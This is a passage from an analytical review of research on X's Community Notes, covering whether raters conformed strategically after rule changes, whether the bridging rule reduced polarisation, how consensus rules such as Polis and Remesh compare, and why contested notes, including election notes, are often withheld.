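The fall in correlation from 0.792 to 0.525 is the most striking result because it comes from the same 1,202 people, all active both before and after the cut-off. Knowing which side a rater and a note were on became much less useful for guessing the rating. This would happen if raters had begun to vote with the other side.

They would probably not produce a drop this large, however. Minority-aligned raters' average distance from zero fell by about a fifth. If everyone's alignment shrank that much, the correlation would drop from 0.79 to about 0.72, assuming that ratings consist of alignment plus random noise and that the reported figure is an ordinary correlation. A drop to 0.525 would require alignment to shrink by about half. The true shift may have been larger than a fifth, because the weekly estimates use old ratings and so lag behind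 behaviour. But for this to explain the whole drop, raters would have had to give the expected consensus about as much weight as their own opinion.

A change in the mix of notes could instead explain much of the fall in the overall correlation. Nearly everyone's alignment with an undisputed note is close to zero, so alignment cannot explain why some people like it more than others. Contributors turned to undisputed notes in late 2022. Controversial notes received 75.6% of all ratings before the cut-off and 53.5% after it, according to one of the study's classifiers. This shift would have lowered the overall correlation even if every rater had judged each kind of note as before.

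How the model is fitted could also contribute. Each weekly fit includes that week's ratings, so the factors used to explain a rating have probably already been adjusted to match it. This inflates the model's apparent accuracy most when there are few ratings per note. As ratings accumulated, the inflation would have shrunk, and the correlation would have fallen too.

The sample also seems oddly small. Alimohammadi and colleagues ran a regression on the same ratings, in which the effect of alignment fell from 1.38 to 0.85. The standard error for the average rating at zero alignment before October was 0.039. Because ratings lie between 0 and 1, a standard error that large points to a few hundred ratings at most, but the 1,202 people active in that period must have cast at least one each. The test therefore seems to rest on a small subset of the ratings. It also shuffles ratings between periods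 as if each were independent, but all the ratings on a popular note share that note's factor, so a few notes could strongly influence the result.

### A sudden drop in a slow-moving measure

For BC, the study uses a regression discontinuity design. This fits one straight line to the nine weekly values before the cut-off and another to the nine after it, then checks for a jump between them.

No early user was subject to the five-point requirement during the window after the cut-off, which ends in early December. Newcomers were already subject to it for more than three weeks of the window before the cut-off. A jump on 1 October therefore doesn't line up with the start of the rule for either group.

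Conformity should not have produced an abrupt drop, because new behaviour shows up only gradually in these cumulative fits. Such a drop is more likely when many raters enter the model at once. Twitter had said in September that it would begin admitting larger groups of applicants more often, and some of those applicants would have reached the minimum of ten ratings in the following weeks.

The p-values are also too small, because the standard errors account for unequal variance but not for the overlap between successive weekly fits. With 18 points and four quantities to estimate, a small fluctuation can look like a break. Repeating the test at dates when Twitter changed nothing would show how often a drop of 0.022 occurs anyway. Even a real drop would be weak evidence about conformity, because BC barely changes when all raters shift towards the average by the same proportion.

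### Controversial topics

Notes on controversial topics became more likely to reach Helpful status after the cut-off, but the increase was smaller than for other notes. Over the first 12 weeks, the gap between the two groups widened by 8.8 percentage points (confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1). It had widened by 11.9 points in the following 14 weeks. The controversial share of newly noted posts fell by 3.4 points.

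Alimohammadi and colleagues report that Twitter relaxed its criteria for Helpful at about the same time, which explains why both rates rose and could also explain the gap. Looser criteria help notes that had narrowly missed the old ones, and notes with broad but lukewarm support are more likely to have done so than notes that split raters into two sides.

Under the bridging rule, insincere Helpful votes from minority-aligned raters should have helped controversial notes, so the relative decline of those notes fits silence better than insincere voting. Alimohammadi and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive and say that they do not by themselves identify a mechanism.

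The topic labels are also unreliable. The main classifier starts from keywords and gave no topic to 64% of notes. Two classifiers based on large language models gave no topic to 29% and 31%. Where all three assigned a topic, they agreed on only 10.89% of notes, although the two language models agreed with each other on about 75%. The low agreement somewhat overstates the problem, because the analysis uses only whether a topic is controversial, and a note labelled politics by one classifier and crime by another counts as controversial either way. But the researchers decided by hand which topics were controversial, and some of their choices are surprising. They classed climate and education as non-controversial, although the education keywords include student loans and school boards, and they classed the rivalry between the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo as controversial.

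They also tried a definition that needs no topics, in which a note is controversial if its factor is among the most extreme fifth. By this measure, the Helpful rate fell from 14.3% to 8.0% for controversial notes and rose from 13.1% to 26.5% for other notes. The gap between the two groups widens under both definitions, which is somewhat reassuring. But controversial notes became more likely to appear under the topic-based definition and less likely under this one. The second definition is also partly circular, because the same ratings determine both a note's factor and its status.

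### Did minority-aligned raters withdraw?

The test of individual raters addresses more directly whether raters fell silent. It follows the 1,052 early users for 12 weeks before and 12 weeks after the cut-off, adjusting for each person's usual habits and for changes that affected everyone in a given week. The share of minority-aligned raters' activity that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Their total activity did not fall and may have risen by about 14% relative to other raters, though that estimate narrowly misses the 5% significance level (p = 0.055).

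The most likely reading of these figures is that minority-aligned raters kept rating controversial notes at about the same pace as before, relative to everyone else, and added more ratings on easier ones. Controversial notes made up about 61% of ratings on average. A fall to 54% is a cut of about 12%, which a 14% increase in total activity offsets almost exactly. This calculation is rough because the averages behind the two estimates weight busy and occasional raters differently.

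Someone collecting points would do that, but so would someone who had started to see more notes on other subjects. Rating easy notes to collect points is strategic, but the votes can still be honest, and no dissenting opinion disappears from the data.

Raters may also choose easier notes to save effort. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) studies whether raters avoid claims that are hard to check, and found that as claims became more difficult, raters were more likely to complain that a note was missing key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect or biased. Disputed political claims often need long explanations, so volunteers with little time may prefer notes on simpler claims, such as mislabelled photographs. This preference would have existed before October too, so it can explain a change only if the supply of easy notes grew or minority-aligned raters became less patient.

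### Should conformity make ratings harder to predict?

The model's error in predicting the following week's ratings rose by 76%, and its error on the ratings it was trained on rose by 117%, from 0.049 to 0.106. Alimohammadi and colleagues list these increases among the signs that raters were behaving strategically.

Their own behavioural model implies the reverse. When raters give weight to a shared forecast, their votes reflect less of their individual quirks and become more alike and easier to predict. Suppose the random part of each rater's private opinion has a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives a squared error of 0.09. If raters put 70% of the weight on their own opinion and 30% on a common forecast, that error falls to about 0.044. Mistakes in the forecasts would add some error back, but raters would typically have to misjudge the consensus by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 to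 return the total to 0.09.

A change in behaviour could raise errors for a while, because the model would still be using raters' old positions, but the effect should be tiny. If the model places a rater 0.11 too far out (the average shift), its prediction for a typical note with a factor of 0.4 is off by about 0.045. The square of that is 0.002, far below the observed increase of 0.071.

Growth is a better explanation. New raters and new notes have few ratings, so the model predicts them poorly. A small dataset would also explain the especially low error on familiar ratings before October, because the model would have nearly as many parameters as ratings to fit. As more people rate each note, the model can no longer fit each rating so closely.

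### What contributors say about their scores

Contributors' own accounts could show whether anyone consciously votes to protect their standing, and interviews by Yoon and colleagues come closest to doing so. The researchers interviewed eight people who respond to misinformation online, including five recruited through X, one of them a former employee. One early contributor had calculated from the public data that they had among the highest counts of helpful ratings. They said, "if there's a score on anything im probably going to grind it", and admitted they were so competitive that they were unsure how many of their ready-made notes they had shared with others.

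Another contributor, a conservative with a large following, cared little about scores, and more about how many people saw a note. They had joined because they did not want the programme "to be dominated by one political ideology". The theory predicts that this kind of rater will feel the most pressure to conform, but this contributor described the opposite motive.

None of the interviewees described rating a note against their own judgement. This is weak evidence that raters do not do so, because the researchers asked about motivation and teamwork, the sample was tiny, and people may be reluctant to admit to insincere votes. The competitive contributor does show that scores can matter a great deal to some people.

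CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reported contributors' complaints nearly three years after the rule change, but they were about matters other than the rule. One contributor had joined to counter false health claims, which often went uncorrected for days or were never corrected. The reporters also found Telegram channels urging followers to vote down notes on the channels' own posts. One such note lost its Helpful status within about a day. People who answer those calls are openly voting against a verdict that has already been reached, so they usually risk no points.

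No other team appears to have replicated the study, and X does not appear to have replied to it. The public data would allow a sharper test, because ratings and status changes are timestamped. Researchers could reconstruct each newcomer's Rating Impact and compare their votes just before and just after they reached five points. If minority-aligned newcomers had been matching the verdict to earn the right to write, they should disagree with it more often once they had that right. Some increase would occur anyway, because people tend to reach five after a lucky run of matches, so the comparison should be with majority-aligned newcomers at the same point. Researchers could also use the extension of 21 December, which gave a new reason to match the verdict to early users just below the threshold but not to those just above it.

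## Did the bridging rule make raters less polarised?

Bertani and colleagues found that in the months after Twitter switched to the bridging rule on 28 February 2022, raters looked less like two opposed groups but rated each other's notes more harshly. They conclude that polarisation among raters and notes decreased. Alimohammadi and colleagues found a similar fall in bimodality that autumn, but interpret it as minority raters hiding their disagreement. A fall in bimodality is consistent with either interpretation, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

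### Partisan rating under the majority rule

Before the switch, contributors rated notes largely along party lines. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that contributors were more likely to call a note unhelpful when its author was a political opponent, and that they tended to write notes on posts by people from the other party.

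Fraxanet, Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking polarization*, found the same divide without asking users which party they supported. They took about 32,000 ratings that 2,676 users gave each other's notes between January and June 2021, and found that splitting the users into two groups best separated allies from opponents. One group was about twice the size of the other. The larger group mostly flagged posts by Republican-leaning authors as misleading, while the smaller one was much more likely to defend them, so the researchers labelled the groups Democrat-leaning and Republican-leaning. Hostility between the groups contributed more to the divide than approval within each group.

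Most of the contributors' ratings were positive. Wojcik and colleagues counted roughly 160,000 ratings from the first 45 weeks of the pilot, of which 58% were Helpful and 35% were Not Helpful.

### Raters' positions before and after the switch

Bertani and colleagues compared English-language notes from the eight months before the switch with those from the seven months after it. They fitted the bridging model to both periods, including the months when Twitter was counting votes, so the results do not simply reflect a change of formula. The three rating options also stayed the same throughout.

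| | July 2021 – February 2022 | March – September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the raw data | 9,813 | 7,895 |
| Notes the model scored | 4,139 | 4,666 |
| Raters in the raw data | 6,155 | 12,813 |
| Raters the model scored | 2,196 | 2,171 |

The study's headline totals of 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors are sums across the two periods. Contributors scored in both periods count twice, so the number of different people is lower than 4,367.

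When Bertani and colleagues fitted the model month by month, the bimodality coefficient (BC) fell for both raters and notes from March 2022, and fell more for raters. They show the monthly values only in a chart. In the full sample, the raters' BC stayed above 0.555, the usual cut-off for identifying two camps, throughout both periods. By the researchers' own benchmark, raters were still in two camps at the end, though BC is an unreliable test for this kind of split.

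They also compared the whole distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic, D, is the largest gap between two cumulative curves. D was 0.128 for raters, which means that the share of raters below some point on the axis differed by 12.8 percentage points between the periods. For notes it was 0.142. Both differences are far too large to be chance, but the test detects any change in a distribution, including a shift or rescaling of the axis, so it cannot establish that the camps became less distinct.

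The number of raters in the raw data doubled, so newcomers could have caused the change. To check this, Bertani and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people whom the model scored in both periods. BC still fell, and the distributions still differed, though by less (D was 0.090 for raters and 0.073 for notes). Turnover probably explains some of the original difference, but not all of it.

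The fixed panel largely excludes persistent dissenters, whose behaviour matters most for the question of conformity. To be scored, a rater had to pass the filter that removes people whose ratings too often differ from the verdict, so everyone in the panel agreed with the consensus fairly often in both periods.

### Fewer clean camps, more negative ratings

Bertani and colleagues also studied who approved of whom, without relying on the model's axis. They drew a tie from one contributor to another when the first had rated the second's notes consistently enough. Two Helpful or two Not Helpful ratings are enough to create a tie, but a single rating is not. This produced 4,881 ties from 91,006 ratings before the switch, and 6,933 from 101,394 after it. The networks therefore describe contributors who rated the same authors repeatedly, and leave out most brief interactions.

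They took two measures from Fraxanet and colleagues. Antagonism is the share of ties that are negative. Alignment is how cleanly contributors split into two opposed groups. To calculate it, a program divides the contributors into two groups so as to minimise the number of misplaced ties, meaning negative ties within a group and positive ties between groups. It then shuffles the plus and minus signs at random, finds the best split again, and compares the two:

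> alignment = 1 − misplaced ties in the real network ÷ average misplaced ties in the shuffled networks

At 0 the real network splits no better than a shuffled one, and at 1 it splits perfectly.

| | Before | After | After, only contributors present before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 4,881 | 6,933 | 3,916 |
| Alignment | 0.740 | 0.649 | 0.620 |
| Antagonism | 0.320 | 0.390 | 0.446 |
| Alignment × antagonism | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

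The last row is not in the study, but follows from a suggestion by Fraxanet and colleagues that polarisation can be defined as the product of the two measures. They reason that a community splits into hostile factions only if there is a lot of conflict and it runs along one line. In echo chambers, alignment is high but antagonism is low, because people mostly approve of their own side and ignore the other, while a community with high antagonism and low alignment has many quarrels that follow no single divide. Measured by the product, polarisation among raters rose slightly after the switch, which does not fit the study's title, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. The text of the paper is more cautious, suggesting that the new rule may have changed the form of the conflict without removing it.

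Negative ratings can rise while camps become less distinct, if the new negative ratings are within camps. Suppose 100 ties include 60 within camps, of which 6 are negative, and 40 between camps, of which 26 are negative. Then 32 ties are negative and 20 are misplaced (6 negative ties within camps and 14 positive ties between them). If seven more ties within camps turn negative, antagonism rises from 32% to 39% and the number of misplaced ties rises to 27. If seven more ties between camps turn negative instead, antagonism rises by the same amount, but the number of misplaced ties falls to 13 and the camps become more distinct. The pattern that Bertani and colleagues found therefore suggests more criticism within camps, although some extra approval between camps could have contributed.

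The established contributors were the ones who became harsher. After the switch, 44.6% of their ties to each other were negative. The published figures imply that only about 32% of the remaining 3,017 ties, each involving at least one newcomer, were negative, the same share as in the earlier period. The rating model's results are consistent with this, as raters in the fixed panel became slightly less lenient (p = 0.007), a change that did not appear in the full sample.

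The reported precision of the alignment scores is misleading. Bertani and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.739 to 0.741 for the earlier network, but they obtained it by resampling only the 100 shuffled networks. The interval doesn't account for chance in who joined, what they rated or which ties passed the threshold, so the real uncertainty must be much larger. However, the drop appeared at every threshold they tried, which is better evidence of a real drop than the very large test statistic.

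Another possible problem is that the program only approximates the best split. On the early Birdwatch data, Fraxanet and colleagues found that a similar approximation gave an alignment score 16% below the exact one, which is more than the 12% drop between the periods. A bigger network could be harder to split well and so appear less aligned. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the network of established contributors was smaller than the earlier one and had the lowest alignment of all.

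### Were the later notes better?

If the bridging rule encouraged contributors to write for both sides, outsiders should prefer the later notes. Bertani and colleagues drew 80 notes at random from each period, and ten people recruited online judged each note. A note's score was the percentage who found it helpful minus the percentage who did not. The average was 15.5 for earlier notes and 28.8 for later ones, so the share of favourable judgements rose from about 58% to 64%.

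The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. If the true difference were as large as the observed one, a comparison of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. Roughly 270 notes from each period would raise that to 80%.

The researchers picked the notes regardless of their status, so the comparison covers what contributors wrote, not which notes the algorithm displayed. It would not show whether the algorithm had become better at selecting notes from an unchanged supply.

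### Other explanations for the spring of 2022

Every contributor came under the new rule at once, so there is no control group. Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that growth and other changes to the platform may have affected behaviour, and that their study cannot establish causation. People outside the pilot also saw notes for the first time within days of the switch.

The timing of the decline does not help much to explain it, because a steady influx of contributors and a slow change of habits would produce similar curves. The researchers see the gradual decline as consistent both with contributors slowly adapting to the new incentive and with the group of contributors gradually becoming more varied.

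The news also changed when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, four days before the switch. Bertani and colleagues did not compare topics, but work by Fraxanet and colleagues suggests that topics matter a great deal. In early Birdwatch data, alignment rose and fell with events, and peaked around subjects such as vaccination and police shootings. On the forums of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, they found that refugees and COVID-19 politics attracted many negative ratings but divided readers less neatly along the usual line than national elections did. If contributors moved to subjects like these in March 2022, antagonism would have risen and alignment would have fallen without anyone changing how they rated. Recalculating both measures within each topic would test this.

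Bertani and colleagues suggest that ratings became more negative because Not Helpful ratings were an easier way to earn Rating Impact. A rater can reject a note for one obvious flaw, but has to check its sources to approve it properly. This may well be true of later contributors, but Twitter introduced Rating Impact on 7 September and the study ends on 30 September, so the score existed for only 24 of the 214 days in the later period. It also applied at first only to newcomers, while the increase in negativity came from contributors who had joined before March.

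A version of the idea still holds if X's older filter on raters was already in force, as it seems to have been by May. Not Helpful verdicts were more common than Helpful ones under the bridging model in these months, so a contributor with no strong opinion who wanted their ratings to keep counting would have matched the verdict more often by voting Not Helpful.

### Two readings of the same decline

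In their study of the eligibility rule, Alimohammadi and colleagues used June to September 2022 as the "before" period, the starting point for conformity. All four months fall inside the "after" period of Bertani and colleagues, where they represent successful depolarisation.

Both studies could be right if raters first became less partisan under the bridging rule and some then began to conform when Twitter introduced Rating Impact. But a single trend spanning both dates, driven for example by growth, could also have produced both results. The published figures cannot be combined to test this, because one team fitted each month separately and the other refitted the model to all past ratings every week. Running one method from July 2021 to May 2023 would show whether BC levelled off over the summer and dropped again in the autumn, or fell steadily, which would weaken both explanations.

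Setting aside the cause of the decline, the two readings differ in what they predict about the raters:

| | Less polarisation | Minority conformity | Can existing data check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which raters move? | Both camps, by similar amounts | Mainly the smaller camp | Partly |
| Do private opinions of notes change? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the shift last when ratings carry no consequences for the rater? | Yes | No, or much less of it | Partly |

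Raters could have become less polarised without softening their politics. The banner on the rating screen told contributors that requiring agreement between people who had disagreed "helps prevent one-sided ratings". A contributor who accepted this might sincerely adopt a new standard for helpfulness and start marking down sarcastic or badly sourced notes from their own side. This would also fit the rise in criticism within camps.

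### Which camp moved?

In the conformity model, everyone moves towards the average rater, so the smaller camp moves further. If one third of raters are at −1 and two thirds are at +1, the average is +0.33. If conformity then moves everyone a fifth of the way to that average, the smaller camp moves by 0.27 and the larger one by 0.13.

The rating model cannot be used to determine directly which camp moved more, because its zero point is arbitrary. Shifting everyone back by 0.07 makes both camps appear to have moved 0.20. Equal movement on the axis therefore does not rule out conformity.

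Researchers could recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans as outside judges to provide a fixed reference. The judges would rate a sample of notes from each period, and researchers would compare their ratings with contributors' ratings of the same notes. If smaller-camp contributors became more favourable to the larger camp's notes than the judges' ratings would predict, while larger-camp contributors did not change, that would be evidence of conformity. If the judges also disagreed less about the later notes, the notes themselves had probably become less divisive. This comparison would need a new survey but no cooperation from X.

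The public ratings also allow an easier check. The measure of alignment combines approval within groups and hostility between them (antagonism), and Fraxanet and colleagues show how to calculate each separately for each camp. If minority-aligned raters had insincerely voted Helpful on notes the majority liked, their ties to the larger camp would have become more positive, which by itself would have lowered antagonism. But antagonism rose in the spring of 2022, so this kind of conformity was probably not the main change at that time. Minority-aligned raters could still have conformed by voting against their own side's unpopular notes. However, if criticism within camps increased equally in both, a shared change of standards would be the more natural explanation.

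### Ratings that do not count

According to the documentation for X's Community Notes, ratings made after a note's first verdict or after its first 48 hours do not count towards the rater's own score, so they have almost no consequences for the rater. If raters conform to protect their scores, they should be more candid in these ratings than in earlier ones.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* offers some support for this from December 2022 onwards. Once X displayed a note, raters who differed from its author turned against it, while like-minded raters became more supportive. Disagreement therefore grew at about the time ratings stopped earning credit. Of 43,782 displayed notes, 30.2% later lost their Helpful status.

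But displaying a note also changes other things. The number of ratings jumps, so different people may be voting, and opponents now have a visible note to try to get taken down. Comparing the same contributors' ratings before and after display would control for changes in who votes, but not for opponents' efforts to get the note taken down.

The 48-hour limit offers a cleaner test because nothing visible happens to the note at that point. For notes still waiting for a verdict, researchers could compare ratings made shortly before the limit with those made shortly after. A sudden rise in dissent among minority-aligned raters after the limit would be strong evidence of conformity. Finding no change would be weaker evidence against it, since many contributors have probably never read about the limit.

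The rule change of 18 May 2022 provides another test. It let ratings beyond the first five on a new note count towards raters' scores, and it falls in the middle of Bertani and colleagues' later period. If contributors were protecting their scores, the sixth and later ratings on undecided notes should have moved closer to the eventual verdict from then on, compared with the first five ratings on the same notes. Sincere raters would have had no reason to change. The test again depends on contributors knowing the rule, so it would work best on the most active ones.

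### An experiment that could decide

None of these comparisons shows what a contributor privately thinks of a note. X could find out with an experiment that varies the reward and the publication rule separately. For each contributor and note, X would randomly decide whether the rating affects the contributor's standing, and say so on the rating screen. X would also randomly choose the majority rule or the bridging rule to determine each note's status, and tell everyone who rates the note which rule applies. The publication rule is randomised by note because contributors affect one another, so everyone rating the same note should be under the same rule.

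Before voting on a note, a sample of contributors would predict the verdict. Afterwards, they would give their own opinion of the note in a confidential survey that X promises not to use for scoring. The important notes are those on which a contributor's opinion differs from their prediction. If contributors conform strategically, they should vote closer to their prediction when the rating counts towards their standing than when it doesn't, and this difference should be greater for minority-aligned raters if they are the ones under pressure. If the bridging rule makes people judge notes more even-handedly, both their ratings and their confidential opinions should be less partisan under it, even when nothing is at stake for the rater.

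People may take less care over ratings that do not count, which would also make those ratings agree less with the verdict. Recording how long contributors spend on a note and whether they open its sources would help detect carelessness. Carelessness should also affect both camps, while the conformity that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe should affect the minority more.

Finding enough ratings would not be difficult. Detecting whether the effect of scoring differs by five points between the camps would take about 12,500 suitable ratings, or several times that after allowing for multiple ratings by the same person or on the same note. Contributors submitted about 60,000 ratings a day between December 2022 and July 2024.

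## How a consensus requirement withholds contested notes without any conformity

Even if such an experiment found no conformity and every rating on Community Notes was an honest opinion, X would still withhold most notes on which the two sides of the axis disagree, because the bridging rule requires agreement that honest people often fail to reach. Strategic conformity would partly hide this problem by supplying some of the missing agreement.

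### Two camps and three rules

In a hypothetical example, 100 contributors, 70 in one camp and 30 in the other, rate three notes sincerely. The larger camp likes the first note, the smaller camp likes the second, and both like the third.

A simple majority rule shows any note that more than half of the raters call Helpful. For the bridging rule, suppose the camps are at +0.6 and −0.6 on the axis, the global mean is 0.2, all raters have average leniency, and there are enough ratings to make the penalties negligible. Averaging the two camps' approval rates then cancels the effect of the axis, so the note intercept is that average minus 0.2. The thresholds are the usual 0.40 for the intercept and 0.5 for the size of the note factor.

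The third rule, which comes from online consultations, requires support in each camp separately. On Polis, participants vote on each other's short statements, and the software sorts them into groups that vote alike. It then ranks each statement by the product of the groups' approval rates. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, as Blair, de Raaij and colleagues explain in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026). *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, also used the lowest rate. Both platforms only rank statements, so the version assumed here also requires at least half of each camp to approve a note.

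| Note favoured by | Approval, camp of 70 | Approval, camp of 30 | All raters | Note intercept | Lower camp rate | Polis product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 10% | 66%, shown | 0.30, withheld | 10%, withheld | 0.09 |
| Minority | 10% | 90% | 34%, withheld | 0.30, withheld | 10%, withheld | 0.09 |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90%, shown | 0.70, shown | 90%, shown | 0.81 |

Moving from the majority rule to either of the others changes only the first row. The minority can now block the majority's note, but its own note stays hidden as before. It has gained a veto but not a voice. The veto takes few people: if 63 of the 70 like a note, 21 objectors among the 30 are enough to keep it hidden. (Birdwatch's old 84% threshold would also have withheld the first note. It stopped protecting a minority once the minority was small enough.)

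The bridging rule is less strict than requiring support from half of each camp. If 90% of the larger camp and 40% of the smaller one like a note, its intercept is 0.45 and X shows the note, although most of the smaller camp objects. The intercept is the same if the two percentages are reversed.

That equal treatment depends on the zero point of the axis lying midway between the camps. If it lies at the average rater instead, the camps are at +0.36 and −0.84, and the intercept becomes the approval rate among all raters minus 0.2. The note that leans towards the majority then scores 0.55 and passes, while the equivalent note that leans towards the minority scores 0.35 and fails. X's penalties on large values help to set the zero point, so they also help to determine whether the two kinds of note are treated equally.

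### What counts as bridging a divide

The Polis and Remesh scores can differ on which statement has the broader support. Blair and colleagues take the same camps of 70 and 30 and suppose that 60 people approve of a statement. The Remesh score is highest when 60% of each camp approves. The Polis score is highest when 30 people from each camp approve, which is everyone in the smaller camp but only 43% of the larger one (0.43 × 1 = 0.43, against 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the even split). Multiplying the rates, as Polis does, therefore gives a minority more influence, although it still needs considerable support from the other camp.

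The two scores also differ in how they treat objectors. Suppose that 30 people in each camp approve, but the camps now have 50 members each. The Polis score falls from 0.43 to 0.36, because the 40 objectors no longer all come from one camp. Research on veto power in voting theory points the other way, since it holds that a large, like-minded group of dissatisfied people should be able to block a proposal. Blair and colleagues leave this dispute open and propose a measure that ignores where the objectors are:

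> pairwise disagreement score = 4 × (approvers in group 1 ÷ all voters) × (approvers in group 2 ÷ all voters)

Both cases now score 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36. The name comes from an equivalent definition, which takes every pair of people who approve of a statement and adds up how often they disagree about other statements.

Blair and colleagues object to Polis and Remesh mainly because each relies on a single division of voters into groups. They instead let every statement divide the voters into those who approve of it and those who don't, score the statement of interest on each of these divisions, and average the results. They prove that a measure must take this form if it treats all voters alike, does not change when every voter is duplicated, and gives a combined set of statements the weighted average of its scores for the parts.

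The choice of groups can greatly affect who ranks as a bridging figure. In an experiment during the 2007 French presidential election, 2,836 people cast approval votes, and 47% approved of the centrist François Bayrou. Pairwise disagreement ranked him first of the 12 candidates as a bridging figure, but the Polis method ranked him eleventh because of how its software had grouped the voters. The Polis ranking also became unreliable when Blair and colleagues hid more than half of the votes, and in a typical Polis conversation about 85% of the possible votes are missing.

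X has a similar weakness because it places raters on one axis. Andreou and Sirivianos note that, according to its documentation, X does this to avoid overfitting and expects to add dimensions as the data grow. Until then, a note can win agreement from people on both sides of an important divide and get no credit for it because the axis doesn't capture that divide.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that more ambiguous statements did no better on a consensus measure in four Polis datasets, and did worse in some. It scored each statement by the lower of two groups' approval rates, so vague statements could have done well if each side had read them in its own way.

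### Which notes X leaves without a verdict

The largest study of what X withholds is by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. They analysed the 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by 1 March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, 11.97% had Helpful status, 2.81% were Not Helpful and 85.22% had no verdict. (Miller and colleagues' figure of about four in five leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.)

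Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used keywords to find notes about four elections. They compared the notes about each election with all notes from the same period, which ran from a month before the vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes reaching Helpful | All notes reaching Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
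| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The second column includes the election notes, so the gap between election notes and other notes is wider than it appears. Scams, fraud and impersonation rarely divide people along partisan lines, and notes about them did far better, with 39% reaching Helpful status.

The gap does not measure how many accurate notes X withheld, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the election notes were right. Contributors may write more careless or partisan notes during a campaign, and some of those should fail. Good sources seem to help. American notes that cited professional fact-checkers reached Helpful status 21.3% of the time. The rate was 26.9% for authors on the right-leaning side of the axis and 17.6% for those on the left-leaning side, perhaps because a conservative who cites a fact-checker is combining a source and political sympathies that don't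 usually go together.

To compare the axis with political ideology, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated X users' positions from which members of parliament they followed, and matched these to an expert survey of parties. They then tested whether the position of a post's author predicted which side of the axis its notes fell on. Given two notes from opposite sides, the post authors' positions ordered them correctly about 81% of the time on average across 13 countries, from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side, and about the same share of notes on Democratic members' posts fell on the other. In Japan and Brazil, the axis also reflected attitudes towards elites.

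The algorithm therefore finds each country's main political divide fairly well and requires agreement across it. This is good evidence that the model works as X intended. It also means that X is likely to withhold the most notes on subjects central to national politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this under-moderation "by design", since X sets both the threshold and the penalties that determine how much disagreement a note can attract and still be shown.

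A consensus requirement can also disadvantage contested content outside fact-checking. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied a simple bridging rule to 70 million links shared on Facebook. The top-ranked links came from better websites, but links on controversial topics could drop in the ranking.

### Simulations with honest raters

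In a simulation, unlike in X's data, researchers can make every rater honest and see what the algorithm does. The simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* gave each rater a leniency, each note a true helpfulness, and both a place on the axis. Raters voted according to X's own rating formula with some random noise, and the researchers ran X's code on the votes.

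When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. The researchers then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with as few ratings per note and per rater as on X. In this simulation, the algorithm withheld 30–40% of helpful notes even without polarised camps (elsewhere the paper gives a figure above 40% for every condition). When raters differed widely in leniency, it withheld more than 80%.

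Much of this loss probably comes from a shortage of ratings, since the algorithm can only roughly estimate a note's helpfulness from a few ratings. The comparison is imperfect because notes also varied more in helpfulness in the larger simulation. Losses were higher when raters mostly rated notes from their own side, and lower when they mostly rated notes from the other side. This matters for X because contributors there tend to rate notes on posts they see in their feeds.

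Some of the assumptions favour the algorithm, because simulated opinions lie on one axis and raters follow the formula. The camps are equal in size, so the simulations do not test what happens to a minority of 30%. A note counts as "helpful" if its number in the model is high enough, whether or not it is accurate. The percentages therefore suggest that a large share of helpful notes can be withheld even when every rater is honest, but they do not estimate how many true corrections X withholds.

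When a coordinated minority in the same simulations suppressed one side's notes in bad faith, the other side's notes were almost unaffected.

### Notes that disappear after X has shown them

X can stop displaying a note after it has passed, because it keeps recalculating the note's score as ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of displayed notes lost their Helpful status. The odds of disappearing were about 18% higher for notes on political posts than for other notes, and about 17% higher for notes on health. They were about 20% lower for notes on the economy and 31% lower for notes on science. Notes on posts by verified users and by accounts with many followers were also more likely to disappear, so X tends to lose corrections on the posts with the largest audiences.

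When X displayed notes that later disappeared, the number of ratings they received rose by 89.5%, compared with 17.3% for notes that lasted, and their surplus of favourable votes over unfavourable ones also grew more. Under a majority rule, this would have made them more likely to stay up. But the extra approval came from like-minded raters and those in the middle, not from the author's usual opponents, who cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display.

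When the researchers reran the algorithm without opponents' later ratings, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose more than those of notes that had lasted. They conclude that polarised voting, more than poor quality, drives disappearance. The evidence that polarised voting drives disappearance is convincing, but the evidence that it matters more than poor quality is less so. Removing a note's critics will usually raise its score whether or not they are right, and the researchers judged quality by the websites a note cited, without checking its claims. However, opponents objected more to notes with high-quality sources after display than before, which makes it harder to explain their votes as objections to bad evidence.

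### The raters who decide

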